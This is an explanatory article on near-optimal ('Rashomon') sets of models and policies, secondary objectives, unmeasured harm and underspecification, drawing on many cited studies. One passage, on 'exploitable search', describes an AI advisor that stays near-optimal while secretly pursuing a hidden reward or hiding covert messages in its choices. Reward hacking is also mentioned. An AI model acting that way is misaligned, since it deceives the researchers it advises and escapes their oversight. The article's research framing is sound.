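# What goes wrong when secondary objectives are optimized inside the set of near-optimal policies

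## What does it mean to pursue a second goal within the near-optimal set?

Machine learning searches for solutions that score best on a chosen measure, the *primary objective*. Very often, many solutions score almost the same but can behave quite differently. Designers therefore decide what score is good enough, and the solutions that reach it form the *near-optimal set*. They then choose among these solutions by some other quality, the *secondary objective*, such as equal treatment of men and women or resemblance to what a person would do.

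Pursuing a second goal within the near-optimal set hardly changes the primary score, but it may cause *unmeasured harm*, meaning bad effects that neither objective registers. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers tested it for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but which drives fast through puddles and soaks people nearby. This is the optimal way to drive for a car that minimizes travel time and whose model of the world doesn't include the effect of splashing pedestrians.

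### Models, policies and their scores

A predictive *model* is a rule that takes the facts of a case and returns a guess, such as whether a borrower will default. Its *loss* is a number that measures how wrong its guesses are. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest loss, the share of cases the model gets wrong, so a model that errs on 8 borrowers in 100 has a loss of 0.08. Training is the search for a model with low loss on examples with known answers. The *test score* is then computed on examples the designers kept out of training.

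When a robot or a game player makes decisions that change what it faces next, the solution is a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation. The rule may involve chance, so *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a beginner's tutorial, defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions. Actions earn *rewards*, numbers that measure how well things are going, and the sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs, because the world can be random as well as the policy. The goal is therefore to maximize the *expected return*, the average over all the ways a run could go. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's only goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected return.

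### The near-optimal set, exactly

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the standard definition for models. Take a class F of candidate models, a dataset, and the lowest loss L* that any model in F reaches on that data. The near-optimal set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

where ε is the *slack*, the amount of primary score one is willing to give up. With a best loss of 0.08 and a slack of 0.01, every model with a loss up to 0.09 is in. The usual name for this collection is the *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the word in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of one crime.

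"Best" means best within F. If the designers consider only short decision trees, a neural network with half the loss does not shrink the set. The loss is also usually computed on the training data, so membership in the set does not guarantee good performance on new cases. For example, one credit-scoring model that Langlade and colleagues present is right 84.2% of the time on training data and 80% on test data.

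For policies the inequality is reversed, because higher returns are better. Write V* for the best expected return and V(π) for the expected return of a policy π. One version admits every policy with V(π) ≥ V* − δ, where the slack δ is in the units of the reward. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, instead require a fraction of the best return, V(π) ≥ αV*, with α = 0.9 as their example. If the best return is 100, then δ = 1 and α = 0.99 admit the same policies. If every run then receives a flat bonus of 900, the best return becomes 1,000. δ = 1 still admits the same policies, but α = 0.99 now admits any policy with a return of at least 990, which was 90 on the old scale. The fractional rule fails when the best return is negative. If V* is −100, for example, α = 0.9 requires a return of at least −90, which no policy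 reaches.

Where one measures the shortfall also matters. The traditional definition, as in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), requires a policy to be within ε of the best from every state. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), measure it only from the initial state. A policy can meet this looser condition and still act badly in situations it almost never reaches, because those situations barely affect the average.

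The terminology is not quite settled. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses "Rashomon set" for policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ internally, for example in which inputs they rely on. The near-optimal set is much wider, since its policies may behave quite differently.

### Find the line, then choose above it

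The procedure has two steps:

1. Find the best primary score, and with it the line that a solution must clear.
2. Among the solutions that clear the line, maximize the secondary objective S. For policies: maximize S(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ.

A solver can optimize a second goal without listing the whole near-optimal set. Langlade and colleagues first solve for the lowest loss. They then minimize one group's rate of positive predictions minus another's, while keeping the loss at most ε above the lowest loss. Flipping the sign of this objective gives the opposite extreme. The method works equally well whether S is a good or a bad objective.

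Zahavy and colleagues do the same with policies. They train one policy to do the task as well as possible, set the threshold based on its return, and then train more policies to differ from the earlier ones while keeping their return above the threshold. In simulation, this produced several distinct ways of walking.

The second goal can also be a safety measure. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way, because its designers overlooked the rug. This harm goes unmeasured until people's feedback tells the robot about the rug. Avoiding the rug then becomes the secondary objective, and the slack limits how much speed the robot may lose to do so.

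A common alternative is to add the two goals together. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives the usual form as w times the task reward plus (1 − w) times the novelty reward, with w between 0 and 1. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid such sums for their robot. Minutes of pushing and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units, the weight takes work to tune, and the result may not guarantee performance on the main task. Slack also requires an arbitrary number, though. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls the weights in a sum "largely arbitrary", but it also says the main disadvantage of ranking the goals is that the user must set a tolerance threshold. The advantage of slack is that the user knows beforehand how much of the primary score may be given up.

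The other extreme is to allow no slack and use the second goal only to break exact ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies policies that maximize a first reward and, subject to that, a second. Scores estimated from finite data seldom tie exactly, so the second goal then has little effect on which policy is chosen.

### A delivery robot with four routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of four routes. The primary objective is reward, and the secondary objective is human-likeness, scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows something nobody records, such as the number of flower beds the robot flattens.

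| Route | Reward | Human-likeness | Unmeasured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 90 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a slack of 1, a route needs a reward of at least 99. Routes 1, 2 and 3 qualify, and the rule picks route 3 because it is the most human-like of them. The robot gives up 0.8 points of reward and triples its human-likeness, but it flattens five flower beds, the most of any route in the table.

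As slack grows, harm rises and then falls. With slack 0, only route 1 passes and the harm is 0. The harm is 1 at slack 0.5 and 5 at slack 0.8. With slack 10, all four routes pass, the rule picks route 4, and the harm is back to 0. A designer who cut the slack from 10 to 1 out of caution would increase the harm.

A weighted sum, which scores each route by its reward plus λ times its human-likeness, behaves differently on the same table. Route 1 wins while λ is below 4/3, route 3 wins from there up to 92, and route 4 wins beyond that. No value of λ picks route 2, although a slack between 0.5 and 0.8 does. It is also hard to tell from λ how much reward will be lost, since the loss is 0.8 points at λ = 90 and 10 points at λ = 93.

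All this assumes that the robot sticks to one route. A policy can also choose between routes at random, and Miura and colleagues show that this can beat every fixed choice. In their example, one path has a primary cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the other has a primary cost of 1 and a secondary cost of 0. A primary slack of 0.3 lets a policy take the second path 30% of the time, which lowers the expected secondary cost to 0.7. The only fixed path within the slack has a secondary cost of 1.

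Mixing routes in the same way makes the delivery robot more harmful. At slack 0.6, the best fixed route is route 2, with human-likeness 0.6 and harm 1. Route 3 on its own fails the test, but a robot that takes route 3 three days in four and route 1 on the remaining day earns 99.4 on average, which just passes. This raises its average human-likeness to 0.75 and its average harm to 3.75.

The numbers in the table are invented, so they show only that such outcomes are possible. Slack can also work as its designers hope. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) reports a trial with a real robot in a household. The robot's first objective was monitoring, and its other objectives included staying out of a certain region. With zero slack on monitoring, the robot incurred the penalty for that region. With some slack, it steered around the region on the way to its goal.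 Avoiding that harm was one of the robot's objectives, whereas no objective covers the flower beds.

### Accident, design and hidden aims

A training run returns one of many possible solutions, and if nobody has thought about which one, the pick is arbitrary. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, which a setting called the *random seed* determines. Parikh cites work by D'Amour and colleagues in which the choice of seed alone substantially changed how networks behaved. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) ask whether an arbitrary pick is good enough, and conclude that it is important to search for fair models deliberately.

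A designer who searches the near-optimal set deliberately chooses a policy from it using a secondary objective, as with the human-likeness rule. The designer can state this objective openly, and any harm is a by-product.

The choice among near-optimal policies may also serve an aim that the system, or a person behind it, keeps hidden. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team calls this *exploitable search* in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Their example is an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. The system keeps its average reward within some ε of a near-optimal agent's and uses the remaining freedom either to maximize a secret second reward or to carry a covert message in its choice of answers. A person can do something similar with ordinary models, for example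 by choosing among many equally accurate models the one that favours a preferred group.

The robot's table shows how the three differ. Suppose the slack is 1 and seeds land on the three passing routes equally often, though real seeds may be less even. Accident then causes an average harm of 2, while the human-likeness rule chooses route 3 and causes 5. A saboteur who wanted the flower beds flattened would also choose route 3, so the route alone does not reveal the motive. With a slack of 10, accident causes an average harm of 1.5 and the rule causes 0, but the saboteur still causes 5. Extra slack can never reduce what a saboteur can achieve, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. This is a reason to keep slack small even when the designer's own objective would do less harm with more of it.

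### KL divergence

A goal like human-likeness needs a number for how far a policy has moved from some reference policy. A common choice is *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, take the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each action by how often the new policy takes it:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

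Suppose human couriers turn left at a junction half the time and right half the time. A robot that does the same has a divergence of 0 from them. If it turns left 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. At 90% it is about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, so that last figure becomes 0.51 if the robot is the reference and the couriers are the new policy. The divergence is infinite if the robot sometimes reverses into a driveway, which no courier ever does, but it stays finite if the robot only drops an action that couriers take.

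Developers of language models usually restrain training by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the model the training started with. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward signal in this kind of training as "at best a proxy objective", whose optimization needs a restraint. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty should keep the new model near the old one and so prevent reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the developers did not want. Some recent models omit the penalty. Subtracting it makes the objective a weighted sum of reward and divergence. The two-step version would set a slack on the reward, then find the policy with the smallest divergence among those whose reward stays within that slack.

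Two policies with a small divergence between them can still have very different consequences. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in a thousand times and the new policy takes it once in a hundred. The divergence is about 0.014, less than for the robot that turned left 60% of the time instead of 50%. If that action is the harmful one, the new policy does ten times as much harm.

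## Why do so many near-optimal solutions exist, and what are they good for?

Breiman raised the Rashomon effect in 2001 as an objection to how statisticians drew conclusions from their models. Two different models can both fit the same data well yet imply conflicting accounts of how nature works. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate, and notes that he did not claim to have noticed it first. Breiman proposed combining many good models into one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, answered that the same problem may recur, because many different combinations may also fit well.

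Fisher, Rudin and Dominici formalized the remark as the set of all models whose loss is within ε of a reference model's loss. They used it to ask how heavily a good model can rely on a given variable, which gives a range instead of a single number. Their reference model is fixed in advance, whereas Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, usually start from the lowest loss on the training data, which gives the L* + ε rule. The choice matters when the reference model is mediocre. If its loss is 0.12 and ε is 0.01, a model with a loss of 0.13 is included even if the best model's loss is 0.08.

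### How large is the set?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr also defined a measure of the set's size, the *Rashomon ratio*, which is the volume of the near-optimal set divided by the volume of all the models under consideration. If the class of models is finite, counts of models replace the volumes.

A lender gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100 and considers only rules of the form "lend if the score is at least t". Each threshold t is a model, and volume is length along the scale. Ten past borrowers had scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Those below 50 defaulted and the rest repaid. A threshold between 45 and 55 makes no mistakes, and one between 35 and 45 or between 55 and 65 makes one mistake. With a slack of 0.1, or one mistake in ten, the near-optimal set runs from 35 to 65. The ratio of its length to that of the whole scale is 30/100, or 0.3.

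Realistic classes have far smaller ratios. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated them on 38 public datasets for decision trees of depth seven, which apply up to seven yes/no tests before predicting. With a slack of 5 percentage points, the ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. Parikh credits the same paper with ratios above 10%, but that does not fit these figures. A fraction this small can still contain a huge number of trees. A full tree of depth seven has 127 tests, so choosing each from only ten options gives 10¹²⁷ possible trees, although many of them make identical predictions.

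On the datasets with large ratios, five standard learning algorithms reached training scores within about 5 points of each other, and the simpler ones did about as well as the complicated ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr explain this with a packing argument. They assume that every complicated near-optimal model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. They then pack as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the near-optimal set. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

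The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which is plausible for simplicity because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones fairly well. For any other secondary objective, a large near-optimal set doesn't guarantee a model with the desired quality unless such models are spread through the class in the same way.

### What more data would remove

Parikh groups the causes of multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

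The statistical causes are small samples and noise. If two models' true losses differ by less than the sampling error, we can't tell from the data which is better. That error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as much data, and this source of multiplicity would vanish only with unlimited data.

More data does not eliminate the near-optimal set, though, if the designer keeps the slack fixed. If the lender had unlimited borrowers, spread evenly over the scores, threshold t would misjudge a share |t − 50|/100 of them. A slack of 0.1 would then admit every threshold from 40 to 60, so the ratio would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and no further. The lender would know that 50 is the best threshold, and that choosing 58 for some other reason would lower accuracy by 8 percentage points.

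Structural causes persist however much data of the same kind one collects. An important one is an unrecorded variable. Records of three quantities X, Y and Z may fit a chain, in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, just as well as a fork, in which Y affects both X and Z. Changing X would alter Y in the chain but not in the fork. To tell the two apart, one needs a different kind of data, such as an experiment, or an assumption that the records cannot test. The same problem arises with the car that splashes pedestrians. If its driving logs contain no splashes, a million more hours of the same logs will not distinguish it from a careful car.

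Parikh also counts the shape of the loss function as structural. A neural network's loss has many low points of nearly equal depth, often connected by paths of almost constant loss. Some of this variety is harmless. For example, reordering the units in a ten-unit layer gives 3,628,800 settings of the weights that all compute the same function.

Procedural causes come from how people build models, which includes where training starts, when it stops, which algorithm they use and which models it can consider. The lasso, a regression method that drops variables to keep a model small, picks more or less arbitrarily between two variables that carry the same information. Better algorithms or a wider class of models could in principle reduce this kind of multiplicity. In practice the causes mix, and Parikh warns that it is hard to say how much each contributes to a given set of near-optimal models.

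### Why noise enlarges the set

Whether someone will reoffend or fall ill within two years depends partly on chance, so data about people are noisy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

The simplest case is noise that flips each label with probability ρ, whoever the person is. A model with error L now errs when it was right and the label flipped, or when it was wrong and the label stayed put. Its new error is

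(1 − L)ρ + L(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

Every model gets worse, but the gaps between models shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so they halve at ρ = 0.25. With a slack of 0.1, the lender can then use any threshold from 30 to 70, and the ratio doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

With only ten borrowers, the effect of noise on the ratio depends on which borrowers' outcomes it changes. If the borrower at 35 repaid and the one at 65 defaulted, the ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If the exceptions are the borrowers at 5 and 95, it stays at 0.3.

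Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer route that runs through the analyst's own decisions:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. For a model with an error of 0.08 the variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07. Flipping a fifth of the labels raises the error to 0.248 and the variance to about 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance.
3. The analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class of models.
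4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.

They demonstrate the last step on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under some assumptions. It holds because the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster with depth than the number of good ones. Switching to shallower trees therefore removes mostly bad ones, so a higher ratio at step 4 doesn't mean that the analyst has gained any good models. Even if the analyst keeps the original class of models, the average difference between the distinct patterns of predictions in the near-optimal set tends to grow with noise.

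Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that small sets of near-optimal models are easy to construct by letting a complicated function determine every label, with no randomness.

### How to explore the set, and what each method misses

For some simple model classes, a computer can list every near-optimal model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin et al., 2022) was the first paper to do this, with an algorithm called TreeFARMS. The algorithm scores each tree by its error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. It keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score. Bounds on the score let it discard whole families of trees without building them.

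The full list can also be used to find how the best tree would change if some cases were removed from the data. Xin and colleagues prove that the list contains the new best tree after the removal of any k cases, provided that ε is at least 2k divided by the product of the number of cases and the best score. With 1,000 cases and a best score of 0.3, a list with ε = 0.02 covers the removal of any three cases.

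The bounds depend on the leaf penalty, as *Falling Trees* (2026) points out, and the penalty can exclude accurate trees. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf and the best-scoring tree has 8 leaves and an error of 0.28, for a score of 0.36. A tree with 20 leaves and an error of 0.20 scores 0.40. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 1.05 × 0.36 = 0.378, so the list excludes the larger tree even though it is 8 percentage points more accurate.

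Enumeration also takes a lot of computation. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up and produces trees in order of quality, so a user can stop early and keep the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) uses an approximation that takes less time and memory and recovers almost all of the set.

Mathematical programming avoids listing the near-optimal models. The method of Langlade and colleagues finds the most and least fair models within the slack, and it works for any class of models whose training problem can be written as a mathematical program. It doesn't show the models between those two extremes, or how they vary in qualities not included in the program.

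For neural networks, the usual method is to train many times with different random seeds and keep the networks within the slack. This finds only networks that the training procedure tends to reach. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares retraining with TreeFARMS on three datasets. In all three, retraining understated how many people receive conflicting predictions, although the paper describes it as a close approximation overall.

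Some substitutes require less compute. One is dropout, which switches off random units in a trained network. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends it because it produces many near-equivalent models with little compute, but they are all thinned versions of the same network. *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) uses the structure of gradient boosting, which builds a model as a sum of small ones, round by round. Training ten alternatives in each of five rounds takes 50 training runs and yields 10⁵ combinations.

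### Equal accuracy, different predictions

A large set matters mainly because its models can make different predictions. Their disagreement about individual cases is called *predictive multiplicity*. A common measure of it is *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. The table shows three models' predictions for ten borrowers, where 1 means "repays" and 0 means "defaults".

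| Borrower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each model predicts correctly for eight of the ten borrowers. Their predictions differ for borrowers 1 to 5, so the ambiguity is 0.5. For half of these people, the prediction depends on which model the lender picked. If all three models had erred on the same two borrowers, the ambiguity would have been 0 with the same accuracy.

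Adding a model to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so retraining, which finds only some of the models, understates it. In the comparison with TreeFARMS, one full set held more than two million trees and had an ambiguity of about 0.52. A person counts as ambiguous if even one tree's prediction differs from the others, so this figure does not mean that the trees are evenly split on half the people.

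A smaller set of near-optimal models can contain more disagreement than a larger one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the units that dropout switched off during training. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the smallest near-optimal sets, but the models in those sets often disagreed more than the models in the larger sets from the other two sources.

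This distinction also clears up an apparent conflict over data whose classes lie far apart. Rudin and colleagues expect large sets of near-optimal solutions there, whereas Parikh expects less multiplicity. If the borrowers at 45 and 55 had never applied, every threshold from 35 to 65 would be perfect. There would be more perfect rules than before, but they would agree about every borrower in the data.

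### The case for using the freedom

Rudin and colleagues see this mostly as good news. Their main example is a dataset on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model reach test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, each with a margin of about two points. An additive risk model that people can read scores highest. An eight-layer neural network gets 72.2%, and a single tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, gets about 72%. A bank would have a hard time arguing that it needs an opaque model for accuracy on this dataset.

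The models also use the data differently. Scrambling one variable, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raises the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. If a variable is unreliable or objectionable, there may be an equally good model that hardly uses it.

The most practical argument for storing the whole set of near-optimal models is that it helps users get the model they want. Ordinarily, when a user spots a flaw in a model and asks for a fix, the analyst has to set up and solve a new optimization problem, which Rudin and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. If the whole set is stored, a simple loop can find the best model in it for any objective, including one the user thought of only after seeing a few models. A doctor or judge therefore doesn't have to state every requirement in advance. Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 sparse trees for COMPAS,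 a dataset on reoffending, in a tool that lets users browse them. The same loop can also check a company's claim that no fairer model of equal accuracy exists, at least within the class that the computer has listed.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that designers wrongly infer, from the way their algorithms trade one objective against another, that the finished models must involve a trade-off too. If the near-optimal set is large and varied, the finished models may not involve one.

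In *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether searching the set is enough to find models that are fair, stable, robust or private, without training for any of those qualities. They chose sparse decision trees because a computer can list the full set, and scored the trees on seven metrics using tabular datasets from high-stakes fields. The set almost always contained trees that matched or beat the output of state-of-the-art methods designed for each quality.

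That is strong support for searching, since one enumeration can replace several specialized training runs. But it does not show that one tree can have all the qualities together. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the study evaluated each property separately, so the fairest tree and the most robust tree may be different trees. The same follow-up finds that large sets help with robustness but leak more information about the training data. The original study also did not measure any harm outside its seven metrics.

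### From tables to neural networks

Near-optimal sets of neural networks exist. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Apicella and colleagues found that nearly all the networks in each pool qualified as near-optimal even when the slack was small.

The finding that a search suffices is harder to apply to neural networks. If TreeFARMS finds no tree that meets a fairness standard, then no tree in that class and within that slack meets it. But if none of 100 retrained networks is fair, a fair network may still exist that training did not reach. For the same reason, 100 harmless networks do not show that the set contains no harmful one.

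The argument from noise is also weaker for data that isn't tabular. Rudin and colleagues limit their claims mainly to noisy tabular data, where most algorithms perform about equally well. They acknowledge that specialized architectures are the clear choice for images and text, so one cannot assume that a simple model will perform as well there.

Changing the random seed may also be a poor way to find variety. Parikh notes that networks trained from different seeds often reason in much the same way despite having different weights. He describes work by Feng and colleagues, who instead trained networks to differ in the human-readable concepts they use. One recognized a tiger by its orange colour and stripes, another by its hunting behaviour, and a third by the surrounding jungle. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies networks of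 this kind and admits only those within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference network's accuracy, on both the task and the concepts. A designer who wants a different kind of solution from a neural network may therefore have to train for it, whereas with small trees, looking through the list is often enough.

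## How differently can equally good solutions behave?

Two neural networks can have the same test score and still behave very differently on cases unlike those in the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a key reason models fail in real use. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that test equally well but may behave differently elsewhere. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score is evidence only about cases of that kind.

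D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a simulated epidemic. At first, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, the counts fit both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. In a town of 100,000, the first pair implies a peak of about 430 people infected at once, and the second a peak of about 30,000. In their own simulations, the forecast peaks also differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

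### Structural and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar *structural failure*, in which the model with the best test score necessarily fails in use. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps for reasons not visible in the photograph, so a model that ignores the ink scores lower on the test. But when the model sees a patient before the doctor does, there is no ink. Retraining doesn't help, because every top-scoring network relies on the ink.

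In an *underspecified failure*, at least one top-scoring model would also behave well in use, but training does not favour it over the others, so the flaw varies from run to run.

A designer with a second goal can fix an underspecified failure without lowering the test score, because the near-optimal set already contains a good model. Fixing a structural failure does lower the test score, and if the drop exceeds the slack, no model in the set avoids the failure.

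### Stress tests and random seeds

A *stress test* probes a behaviour that the ordinary test score does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- A *stratified* test splits the ordinary test cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's accuracy across them.
- A *shifted* test takes cases from a different source or alters them all in the same way, for example by using a new camera or adding simulated snow.
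- A *contrastive* test changes one detail of a single case, such as "a man" to "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

To detect underspecification, researchers train the same model many times, changing only a small part of the procedure, usually the random seed. They confirm that the ordinary scores are nearly equal and then run stress tests. A wide spread in the stress-test scores could have other causes. Where they can, they therefore check whether the ordinary score predicts the stress score, which would mean the models were not equally good, and whether the stress test has so few cases that the spread may be chance.

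In one experiment, 50 image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread is evidence of underspecification, but the lower average is not, because it affects all the classifiers and training with another random seed would not fix it.

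### Eye scans from a new camera

The main medical example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies on images from the United States and India, varying only the random numbers at the start of fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The ordinary test used 3,712 images, and the stress test used 287, all from a camera type absent from the training data.

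They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation is inevitable with only 287 images, but the difference was still significant in a statistical test that allowed for sample size (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). The paper reports the spread in multiples of the ordinary test's standard deviation, not as raw AUC, so it is hard to tell how many patients the choice of seed would affect.

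The copies also differed in calibration, how well a predicted risk matches the share of patients who turn out to be ill. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers everyone above a set predicted risk could therefore refer different patients depending on the seed.

A similar experiment with ten skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between the classifiers within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would explain only for type IV (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

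The kidney injury study shows that a model can rely on a doubtful signal it doesn't need. Hospitals order blood tests at certain hours and in certain combinations, and a model can use these habits to predict injury. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant blood tests, two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Yet in a preliminary trial, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data.

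### Stereotypes in a language model

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. On the ordinary test, the correlation between a model's judgements and people's ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

For each profession, the contrastive stress test took a model's similarity score for a pair such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking", and subtracted the score when "a man is walking" replaced the second sentence. A model with no gender association for doctors should give a difference of about zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation between these differences and the percentage of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

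Results were similar on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work comparing different types of model had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

Choosing the most accurate model would hardly help, because accuracy was almost unrelated to the gender correlation (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 on the two tasks). However, the gender correlation measures how closely a model's associations follow the employment figures, not how large those associations are, so a model at 0.7 does not necessarily make bigger errors than one at 0.3.

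### Variety that random seeds do not find

None of these training runs had a secondary objective or rewarded stereotypes, yet some seeds produced models with stronger stereotypes than others. The experiments therefore show that the near-optimal set contains harmful models and that chance can select them, but not that optimizing a secondary objective would favor them.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) adds variety as a second goal. Its measure of underspecification is stricter than the Rashomon set because it counts only low-loss models that also make different predictions on unfamiliar data. Every pair of models must disagree on nearly every unfamiliar input. With two possible labels, three models can't meet this requirement, because at least two of them must agree on any given input, so the definition works better as an ideal than as something to compute.

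The method trains several models at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features. It measures reliance by the *input gradient*, which is how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Another penalty discourages reliance on single pixels that would never matter in natural images.

The researchers tested the method on collages of four small pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle). In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label, so a model could use any of them. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the digit. This model was about 99% accurate when the digit was informative and no better than a coin toss when only another picture was. For each picture, at least one of eight models trained to differ learned to use it. After fine-tuning, the best model for each picture came within two percentage points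 of the highest accuracy the researchers considered achievable.

The researchers kept most of a network fixed and retrained only its final classifier on real images of tissue that may contain tumours. Different seeds gave almost identical accuracy at hospitals absent from the training data. Adding the penalty for similarity produced some classifiers that did better there than the ordinary one and others that did worse. With both penalties, the best of 12 classifiers reached 81.6%, up from 68.4%, but the researchers needed labelled images from the new hospitals to identify it. A designer who sought variety without that check could release one of the worse classifiers instead.

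### Policies that behave identically until the world changes

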